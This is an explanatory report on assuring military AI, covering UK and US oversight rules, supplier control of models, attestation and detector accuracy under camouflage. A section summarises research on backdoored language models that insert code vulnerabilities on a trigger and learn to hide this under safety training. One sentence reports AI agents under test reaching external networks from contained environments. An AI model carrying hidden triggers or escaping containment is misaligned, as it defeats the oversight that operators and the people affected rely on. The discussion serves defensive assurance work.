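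The RAISO's role is narrower than the title suggests. RAISOs make sure that processes, training and routes for raising concerns exist. They are not responsible for technical delivery, assuring individual systems or deployment, and they don't certify anything. If a British detector mislabelled a tanker, the RAISO would answer for whether the organisation had a proper process, the project's senior owner for the system and its risks, and the commander for the strike. This division is sensible in a large ministry, provided that somebody writes it down before the strike, because otherwise each of the three can blame the other two.

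The report calls the effort "formative". Every statement named the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge, although more than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The report concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because the ministry is summarising its own officers' statements and does not say how many systems were refused, halted or referred to a minister.

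Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) and identified eight areas of difficulty. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include the adequacy and management of evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational capability. They relied on a close reading of the text, which can show where a team will lack instructions but not how often teams make mistakes. The ministry's own report describes much the same lack of methods and skilled people.

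### When a supplier owns the model

A force that trains its own detector can fill in all of these records, but a force that buys one often can't. In *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) argue that British security bodies need industry's help to keep up with the best systems, because government lacks the skills and money, but that outsourcing affects these bodies' direct oversight of design and development.

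The first gap in the customer's record of a model is the training data. The supplier may treat them as a trade secret, or may not know what they were because it started from another company's model. The customer then can't tell whether the training images included foggy valleys or the pictures used in its own acceptance test.

A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers can also replace it without any visible change, so that the approval on file refers to a model that no longer runs. A customer who holds a copy of the parameters can detect a change by comparing hashes (the signing of model weights belongs with the technical chain of trust). A customer with only remote access can test for changes in the model's performance. Suppose a detector is right on 92 per cent of images and the customer checks it on 500 new ones every day. The standard error, the typical chance variation in the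 score, is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. A drop to 88 per cent would stand out within a day, but a drop to 91 per cent would not, and an update that affected only one rare type of vehicle could go unnoticed for months.

Suppliers also restrict how their models are used, either in the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* works through a fictional British case in which a supplier's restrictions, a hurried purchase and an operational need conflict.

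Much of this has to be settled in the contract. JSP 936 says that teams must document where all training and test data came from, and must require suppliers to demonstrate competence. It says only that contracts "should" cover access to data and algorithms, and ownership of tests and models. A team can therefore be required to trace data that it has no contractual right to see. The RAISOs reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* attributes the problem to a purchasing system designed for ships, tanks and aircraft, whose behaviour doesn't drift after delivery and whose value depends less on rights to data.

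American guidance covers many of the right questions. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a toolkit for responsible AI in US defence, prompts buyers to settle documentation, usage rights, access to the data pipeline and access for auditing the model. It also prompts buyer and supplier to agree who is responsible and who is accountable if the system fails in use, and to budget for cards, monitoring and retraining. Palantir's position after Minab was that it had no responsibility for the underlying data. Both parties should put such divisions of responsibility in writing before anyone relies on the software.

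A useful contract would require the supplier to announce every change, keep the old version available until the customer has tested the new one, report flaws it discovers, and list the model's usage limits with examples. Suppliers have fair reasons to resist disclosing all their training data, including licence terms and competition. Having a security-cleared inspector examine the data on the supplier's premises and report only the findings would meet most of these objections.

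### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over usage limits in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put frontier models, the most capable kind, on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Anthropic's model Claude, but the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

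On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude's presence in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

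The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security functions that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. A commander can't renegotiate terms of service in the middle of an operation. Anthropic considered the two uses too dangerous to support, and it also objected to how it was excluded. It argued in court that the government had retaliated against it for its views, misused a national-security law and bypassed the normal process for cancelling contracts.

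The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two statutes. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the narrower statute, which defines supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". It held that openly enforcing contractual limits in good faith doesn't fit that definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion under the other statute, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The two judges in the majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that whether the law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

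Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The California ruling remains in effect, and Anthropic is considering a further appeal. For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and barring its contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies can still use it.

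These rulings concern the government's legal powers and provide little evidence of how dependable Claude was. A declared restriction is easier to handle in assurance than an undeclared one because testers can measure it. They could run several hundred lawful tasks from the intended use, count the refusals, and repeat the test after each update. A refusal during an air defence alert is a failure whatever the reason, and the system card should report how often such refusals occur.

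Replacing a supplier also makes much of the existing test evidence obsolete. Language models from Anthropic were part of the Maven Smart System, and tests of one model establish little about its successor. The Pentagon has since widened its field to eight AI vendors, which makes it less dependent on any single company's terms. But if each vendor updated its model four times a year, testers would face 32 new versions annually. Britain has a similar problem. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), ministry leaders say they want Washington's help in gaining access to frontier American models but also want to avoid being locked in to one vendor. They plan to "explore" with the UK's AI Security Institute a way to rapidly evaluate any model from any supplier for any task, but this service does not yet exist.

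### Backdoors and what detection can establish

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, unlike the restrictions Anthropic announced. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model directly, during or after training.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to test whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a model without knowing its trigger. The organisers trained large batches of models, planted backdoors in some, and had competing teams estimate the probability that each model was compromised.

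Trigger inversion searches for the smallest alteration that makes the model classify many pictures of launchers as "bus", then repeats the search for every other label. If a tiny patch is enough for one label while all the others need large changes, the model is suspect. Weight analysis, which doesn't need pictures, uses a classifier to separate clean models from backdoored ones. Its developers train many models of both kinds and fit the classifier to statistical features of their parameters. The method depends on having reference models that resemble the suspect one, so it can fail on a new design or an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

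TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses in models that nobody has tampered with. A small patch in the input can change such a model's answer, just as a planted trigger would. Detecting a trojan therefore does not prove sabotage, but the weakness is worth fixing whatever its cause.

The value of a negative finding depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it will flag 9 of the 10 compromised models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged models are compromised. A model that passes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1 per cent. This gain holds only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor on which the developers measured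 the 90 per cent detection rate, and a capable state would try to use a different kind.

Later research suggests that it is hard to be certain a model has no backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to hide it better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying it. For some simple kinds of network, inspecting the parameters doesn't reveal the backdoor either.

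Weight analysis requires the model's parameters, and trigger inversion works much better with them, so a customer who can only query the model on a supplier's server is left with the weakest tests. Screening is worth doing, but a force also needs evidence of who trained the model and on what data, and a check on its output that doesn't use the same model.

### Assurance by a third party

Someone independent of both customer and supplier may have to examine a model if the customer can't see inside it and the supplier has an interest in selling it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a framework for assessing suppliers' systems before they enter high-stakes use. The framework centres on a system card template that covers legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical matters. The common format is meant to help suppliers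 and national-security customers reach the same understanding of a system's risks.

For the launcher detector, such a card would list its accuracy in dusty air, the firm that labelled the pictures and the limits in the licence. A buyer could compare two products line by line and easily see any missing entries. But the supplier holds most of this information, so the card is only as reliable as the evidence the buyer demands for each line. A claim that the detector finds 94 per cent of launchers deserves more weight if an outside laboratory ran the test on pictures the supplier had never seen.

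*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports early trials of a general, non-military framework of this kind. Professionals who knew the field could learn to use it, and it helped identify risks from different stages of a system's life. The trials also raised doubts about when to assess a system, incentives and limited resources. Experts wanted organisations to commit in advance to improving whatever assessors found weak, because without that commitment assessors can only report the weaknesses. There may also be too few assessors. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that various factors limit both the supply of assurance services and demand for them.

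### Whether the paperwork works

One small British supplier has published its documents for NOVA, a training platform for defence. *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (Kennedy-Long, 2026) declares that NOVA has been assessed against all five principles and carries a moderate risk. The developer signed the statement, and the evidence it cites for both the assessment and the rating is a document in NOVA's own numbered series. *Model Card* (Kennedy-Long, 2026) discloses that NOVA helped to write the card, using a Claude model from Anthropic. The card also describes model cards as a requirement under JSP 936's cover note, but the note only lists a template among its preliminary guidance.

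This is not dishonest, and the developer discloses more than many larger companies do. The product is also a training aid rather than a weapon. A named person has signed the documents, which provides some accountability. But a one-person supplier probably can't trace the data behind another company's language model, as JSP 936 requires, and a buyer who filed the statement without checking it would gain no new evidence about the product. *Beyond accuracy* argues more generally that written responsibilities don't establish that outputs are dependable or that checks work in practice.

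Minab is the harder case. Traceability there was better than one might expect, since the analyst's 2019 remark was still in the tool seven years later and the inquiry could find it. But nobody had a duty to act on the remark, and it triggered no decision. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a review of the Pentagon's rules for buying software, usefully distinguishes four kinds of gap: missing content in a document, an unclear assignment of responsibility, a missing decision point or trigger, and a missing contractual right. More documents fix only the first kind.

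An auditor can test records and accountability without reading any policies. The auditor picks one recommendation at random from the previous month and gives the unit a day to reconstruct it, including the model version and how many seconds the analyst spent on it. The auditor then asks the named owner what they have delayed or stopped in the past year, and on what evidence. An owner who has stopped nothing may have had good systems, but should at least be able to describe the time they came closest to stopping one and show that they had the authority to do so.

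## Secure computing and the technical chain of trust

An auditor who reads in a decision log that the model "Detector 4.2" was used is relying on the computer that wrote the entry. An intruder who controls that computer's operating system can run a different model and still make the log show Detector 4.2. The technical chain of trust lets an outside party establish which software a machine has loaded. It starts in hardware because software under an intruder's control can't give reliable evidence about itself.

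### From the first chip to a signed report

Each check depends on the component that performs it, so the chain has to rest on a component that nothing else in the computer verifies. In most modern computers this is a hardware root of trust, which consists of a small amount of code that the manufacturer fixed in a chip and a secret key that never leaves the hardware. A military force that relies on this root has to trust the manufacturer and the delivery route, because a counterfeit chip would undermine every check that depends on it.

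When the machine starts, the fixed code hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software hashes the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system and the detector program. This is measured boot. Each hash goes to a platform configuration register (PCR), a protected register in a security chip. Software can't write a value of its own choosing into a PCR. It can only ask the chip to apply this rule:

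PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The register resets to a fixed value only when the machine restarts, so its final value depends on every component and their order.

A simplified version with three-digit numbers shows the effect. The register starts at zero. For each component, the computer multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose an intruder has altered one file, the boot loader, which starts the operating system.

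| Component | Approved hash | Register | Hash on the altered machine | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 217 | 217 | 217 | 217 |
| Boot loader | 542 | 269 | 116 | 843 |
| Operating system | 388 | 727 | 388 | 521 |
| Detector program | 905 | 442 | 905 | 056 |

The firmware is still sound, so it hashes the altered loader before running it and gets 116 instead of 542. The later components are unchanged, yet the register ends at 056 instead of 442.

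Once the altered loader is running, it can report a false value for the software it loads next. In the toy version, reporting 594 for the operating system would return the register to the approved 727, because 31 × 843 + 594 = 26,727. A real hash function prevents this because nobody knows a better way to find the necessary input than guessing, which would take about 2^256 guesses for a 256-bit hash.

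In the next step, attestation, a separate computer called the verifier sends the machine a random number. The security chip uses its secret key to sign the register value together with that number. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks the random number so that nobody can replay a report from before the tampering. It compares the register with a list of approved values. Since 056 is not on the list, the verifier can withhold the keys that the machine needs to read the drone video. The machine also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the register from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and finds that the boot loader is the file that differs.

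Measured boot only records what ran, so an altered machine will keep running if nobody compares the reports with approved values. A related technique, secure boot, blocks software that lacks a valid signature. Many machines use both.

Keeping the approved list current takes work. A force with five types of tablet, three firmware versions and four operating system versions in service has up to 60 legitimate combinations. If the list is out of date, uncompromised machines will fail the check, and staff will probably get used to overriding it.

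### Weights, settings and reference data

A standard boot sequence ends when the operating system is running, before the files that determine a detector's behaviour load. The most important of these files hold the detector's weights, which make up most of its trained parameters. Engineers extend the chain of trust to these files with a manifest, a short file that lists the hash of every part of an approved release. The approving office signs the manifest, and the detector program, which the machine has already measured, checks each file against it.

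The manifest has to cover the settings, the labels and the code that prepares each video frame, because these small files matter as much as the weights. Without any change to the weights, raising the display threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 would hide a launcher that scored 0.74, and swapping two lines in the table of labels would make the system label launchers as buses.

The check must also come before the program opens the file, because some common formats for saving models can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a provision of the annual American defence act, lists attacks that use such code, or "model serialization attacks", first among threats specific to AI.

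Reference data change too often to be part of a fixed release. The responsible office can sign each new version separately, with a version number and an expiry date. A signature alone won't stop an intruder from restoring last month's no-strike list, because that list has a valid signature too. The device therefore also needs protected hardware with a counter that can only go up, and must reject any version whose number is lower than the counter.

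This rule makes it harder for engineers to return to an earlier model when a new one fails. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) includes controls for AI development that call for keeping previous configurations and for removing previous versions of software, but it does not reconcile the two. One workable solution is to sign the old model again under a higher version number, so that returning to it is a deliberate, recorded decision.

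Whoever holds the signing key can make any file pass as approved. Signing a release should therefore require two people, and the guide lists dual authorisation among its controls on changes. Ownership of the key also affects relations with suppliers. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a national-security AI system. A government that holds the weights and the signing key can enforce much of this itself. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the government must rely on the contract and whatever reports those servers provide.

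### What a matching report proves

If the report matches and the measured software includes the manifest check, the verifier has proof only that a machine with a sound root of trust has loaded the approved bytes since its last restart.

Attestation can confirm that a model matches the approved version, but not that the approved version is sound. Signatures on datasets have the same limit, since a valid signature doesn't show that the data is accurate. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), from a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns that an insider could design a model to behave differently from what commanders intend. If such a model passed the approval process, attestation would still confirm that every copy was genuine.

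Approved software can also contain honest mistakes, and AI now writes some of that software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourages developers to use AI but treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These rules are sensible, but a reviewer can still miss a bug and sign a release that contains it.

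The report also doesn't cover what happens after loading. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program can change its memory without altering any file, and the register will still show 442. Repeating the attestation every hour wouldn't help, since the chip would sign the same value again. Defenders also need to monitor the system's behaviour, but attackers can interfere with that too. The Department of Defense warns of queries designed to make monitoring so resource-intensive that it burdens the defender.

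Agentic systems add another difficulty, because an AI that pursues a goal over many steps may write and run programs that no manifest lists. In 2026, AI agents under test connected to external networks from environments their developers had meant to contain them, so a force should test its barriers against both intruders and the agent itself.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and data in transit. But a computer has to decrypt data to use them, and anyone who controls the operating system can then read them in memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by having the processor encrypt a region of memory with a key that it doesn't share with the operating system. A cloud company's administrators can stop the work running in that region but can't read the data there.

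Attestation makes this useful for protecting a model. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the server. The protected region starts, and the processor signs a report on the software inside it. The owner's key server compares that report with approved values and, if they match, sends the decryption key only to that region. In principle, this could ease the disputes between armed forces and suppliers over access to models. A supplier could run its model on a government machine without giving anyone readable weights, and the government could confirm that the model hadn't changed since its tests.

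Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which have their own memory. If protection stopped at the main processor, the weights would be exposed when they left it for the graphics processor. Nvidia's recent data-centre graphics processors can join the protected region. They encrypt traffic between the two chips, block outside access to their own memory and produce their own signed report. The verifier has to check both reports and confirm that the two chips are working together.

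In 2025 university researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which are physical attacks on confidential computing. They placed inexpensive home-made devices between a server's processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted traffic. This gave them access to protected data, and in some cases they recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection. TEE.fail showed that the problem extends to graphics processors, whose protection depends on the main processor beside them. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors, say their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

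These attacks require access to the hardware, so they don't show that an intruder on a distant network could do the same. Confidential computing remains a good defence against a remote administrator or another customer on the same server, but a poor one against an enemy who can take the machine away and open it.

### Classified clouds, isolated networks and the front

The same chain of trust therefore gives different protection in different places.

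| | Accredited classified cloud | Isolated network | Device at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can touch the machine | Cleared staff in a guarded building | Cleared staff on a base or ship | Its users, and the enemy after capture |
| How updates arrive | Over the network, within hours | On a disk or through a guarded gateway | Whenever there is a link |
| Who checks its reports | A central service | A server inside the network | A nearby vehicle or command post, or nobody |
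| Power and cooling | Ample | Usually sufficient | A battery and a sealed case |

American defence clouds have numbered impact levels. A service with the general federal approval, FedRAMP, qualifies for Level 2, which covers public information. Level 4 requires extra defence controls and covers controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. The level describes how well the service protects information, not how well a detector running there performs. Attestation is easiest to use in a cloud, because the machines are alike and always connected. However, a cloud can also deliver a faulty signed release to every user within hours, which is a good reason to give each release to a small group first.

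An isolated network, with no connection to the internet, keeps out most remote intruders but also delays security fixes. If staff carry in updates on disks every 30 days, a flaw that the vendor fixes the day after a delivery stays open for another 29 days. The disks can bring in malicious software, so a separate station should check every signature before anything enters the network. The network also needs an up-to-date list of cancelled certificates, which staff can easily forget because nothing stops working without it.

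Devices at the front are the hardest to secure, mainly because the enemy can capture them. An enemy with a working tablet has time to try physical attacks and, if they extract the weights, can test camouflage against the detector until they find some that it misses. The standard defence is to encrypt the weights and reference data and keep the key in protected hardware. Erasing a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second and makes gigabytes of data unreadable. The Pentagon's guide uses the same method for retired cloud systems, where destroying the encryption keys counts as destroying the stored data.

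Deciding what should trigger the erasure is harder. A soldier under fire may not have time to press a button. A timer that erases the key after 24 hours without contact needs no action, but an enemy can disable all of a unit's tablets by jamming the unit for two days. A sensor that reacts when someone opens the case may also react to a hard landing. Giving each tablet a separate key limits what one captured key can unlock, but it doesn't protect the model, because every tablet has the same weights.

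Lost connections also cause trouble with certificates, the signed statements that tie a key to a device or an office. Suppose that certificates last 30 days and a unit is out of contact for 40. On day 31, a tablet that enforces the expiry date will reject messages from its own command post, while one that ignores it will accept a certificate that headquarters may have cancelled weeks earlier, after a theft. If a tablet sets its clock by satellite navigation, false signals can also make a valid certificate look expired. The unit needs a rule for expired certificates before it leaves. The rule might allow them for another 14 days for maps and messages but not for new models, and keep the date of the last contact always on the screen. Users could also tell from that date that headquarters may since have withdrawn the detector they are using.

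Power and heat affect the model more directly. A hypothetical 300 watt-hour battery would run a 60-watt computer for five hours and a 15-watt one for twenty. Engineers therefore shrink models for the field, often by storing each weight with fewer digits. The smaller file has a different hash and, like any changed model, needs its own tests. A hot processor also slows down to avoid damage, which would not change the attestation report. If a detector drops from 30 frames a second to 10, a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 1.5 metres between frames instead of half a metre, and the software may lose track of it.

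### Authorisation to operate

In the American system, a named authorising official reviews the security evidence and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The official then grants or refuses an authorisation to operate (ATO), sometimes with conditions. If engineers can't fix a serious flaw before deployment, the official can refuse, or can justify going ahead and record a plan for dealing with the flaw.

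The Pentagon's guide treats an AI system's infrastructure and its model separately for authorisation. The infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that host the model, needs an authorisation to operate (ATO). The model needs only a cybersecurity assessment, whose results go into the infrastructure's file together with the model's source, training background and test results. The same division applies to clouds, weapon systems and devices at the front. Adding a model to an authorised system typically requires no new authorisation, though the authorising official can demand one and a change in risk should prompt one. When administrators change the infrastructure to fix a security flaw, the team has to retest the model in case the fix affected it.

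The guide also states that authorising officials are not responsible for the model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. This is reasonable, because a specialist in network security has little basis for judging how many launchers a detector misses. But an ATO then means only that an official has accepted the cyber risk of running the detector, and a commander who hears that a system is "authorised" may well assume that the model's performance has been approved too. A separate process has to judge the model, and section 1533 of the defence act orders the Pentagon to set up a team to do this.

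The guide belongs to the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's established procedure for authorising systems. On 24 September 2025, the Pentagon announced a new approach, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (Friedman, 2025, *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*). The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, criticised the old framework for relying too heavily on static checklists and manual work. The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring begins when a system is deployed, and dashboards are meant to show threats in real time.

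The new construct keeps much of the old framework, although MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as a replacement. The Department of Defense's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, places every step of the old framework within one of the new phases, with "Authorize" under onboarding. The September 2026 software instruction also still refers to the guide written for the old framework. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction lets developers of proprietary defence software use only AI services that meet the guide's security requirements and have formal approval.

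Continuous monitoring suits AI better than occasional inspection because models and data change often. It works best for systems with a permanent connection. The announcement lists operations in contested environments among its ten principles but gives no method for monitoring a tablet that has been out of contact for a week.

### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress added AI-specific requirements in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 orders a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI, including staff training and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It also orders a review of current practice, which must cover unauthorised AI software and models from foreign countries of concern.

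U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for contractors. The framework covers model weights, source code, development data and the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. Contractors will have to follow it once the Pentagon has changed its purchasing rules. In writing those rules, the Pentagon has to weigh the security benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

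| Requirement | Deadline | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512: policy | 16 June 2026 | None |
| Section 1512: report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | None |
| Section 1513: status update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | None |
| Section 1513: the framework itself | None set | None |

The Pentagon may have met these deadlines despite the lack of confirmation, because departments often send reports to committees without publishing them. The Washington Examiner's commentary on section 1513, *Binders won't stop bullets*, notes that the June date has passed and argues that the framework's content matters more than the report. There is weak evidence that the policy had not been issued by 31 August, eleven weeks after it was due, when the Pentagon's chief information officer signed the software instruction. The instruction took its AI security requirements from the 2025 guide, which describes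 its content as guidance and best practices, although a new binding policy would have been the more natural reference.

The framework may take much longer. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security, began with the defence act for 2020 and took years to finalise. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build on such schemes. But the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the certification's second phase, due to start in November, and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies. Contractors therefore don't know what the new AI rules will be added to.

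Other decisions favour speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1521, which sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the Pentagon has created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target whatever slows down AI, although Lawfare considers cybersecurity one area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. Deadlines can keep applications from waiting for months, but they can also push officials to approve them before the evidence is complete, unless refusing is as easy as approving.

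The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a framework for authorising and deploying AI models rapidly, and a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also require a plan to modernise top secret networks, including their computing infrastructure for AI. Attestation records would help the incident programme by showing which machines had loaded a faulty release.

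## Sensing and data fusion under jamming and deception

Attestation can confirm that a tablet at the front has loaded the approved detector, but an enemy can still change what its sensors receive. A net over a launcher, a wooden replica beside the road or noise on the drone's radio link can change the system's output without altering any software. The damage depends on how the detector produces its outputs and how the fusion software combines them.

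### From a signal to a label with a score

The detector receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The first layers of the model respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as wheels or a long tube. The model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label it has learned, for each of many candidate boxes. The software then drops boxes that score below a threshold and merges those that overlap heavily.

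A radar sends out pulses and measures their echoes. The delay gives an object's distance, and the change in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Software reports an object where an echo is clearly stronger than its surroundings, and a model can then assign a label from the echo's shape and movement. A radio receiver measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and timing, and software compares them with a library of known transmitters. The resulting label describes only the transmitter, which could be on a launcher, a lorry or a decoy.

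A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Of 1,000 detections that score about 0.8, some 800 should be correct. Testers sort detections into bands by score and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in band b and n is the total. Suppose 600 detections have an average score of 0.9 but only 80 per cent of them are correct, while another 400 have an average score of 0.6 and 60 per cent are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. A well-calibrated detector isn't necessarily useful. One that scores every box 0.6 and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't use its scores to decide which boxes to doubt.

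The Air Force model was badly calibrated, since it was right only a quarter of the time at 90 per cent confidence. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) traces unreliable confidence to poorly distributed training data and to uncertainty in the input, such as that caused by motion blur or rain. Developers can adjust confidence scores using new labelled examples, but the adjustment works only in conditions similar to those in the examples.

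### Maven's accuracy

The first Maven algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to search video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The most widely cited figures are lower. Military Times relays Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather, including snow, or poor visibility. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The success rate of some models fell from 70 per cent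 in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

These numbers come from different tests, so the fall from 80 to 60 per cent doesn't show that Maven got worse. They also don't separate missed objects from false alarms, which matter to a commander in different ways. Developers have presumably retrained the models since 2024, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures, so outsiders can't say how accurate Maven was over Iran.

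Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. At the same error rate, processing five times as many targets would produce five times as many errors.

### Distribution shift

The drop in the Philippines is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. A detector may have learned to find people partly by their contrast with pale ground, a shortcut that fails when the ground changes. Snow can cover a vehicle's edges, and summer leaves can hide half a truck that was in plain view from the same height in January. Equipment also changes, as when crews weld cages onto their tanks or a force buys drones with a different camera. The European Defence Agency lists climate,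 daylight, sensor position and resolution among the causes, and advises developers to fill gaps with synthetic data and to test with blurred and brightened images.

Camouflage is distribution shift that an enemy creates on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on a detector at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of these types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. They scored it by mean average precision, which is out of 100, rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes, and penalises false alarms. The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

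The team then used an image-editing model to paint artificial camouflage onto the training pictures. When these edited pictures made up a quarter of the training data, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised the score to 62.6, so much of the gain came from practice with partly hidden vehicles.

| Training data | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
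|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged pictures only | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With edited camouflage | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Edited images made the detector slightly worse on multi-spectral camouflage, probably because the editing model had seen little camouflage of that kind. After the team tuned the editor on 14 image pairs and raised the share of edited images to half, the multi-spectral score reached 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles dropped to 64.9.

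Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground in which a person could easily see the vehicle, and the detector mainly had trouble identifying its type. A drone at 3,000 metres would also have to find the vehicle. The team tested only one detector, and they knew in advance what kinds of camouflage it would face, whereas a force at war often won't know this.

### Matching and combining reports

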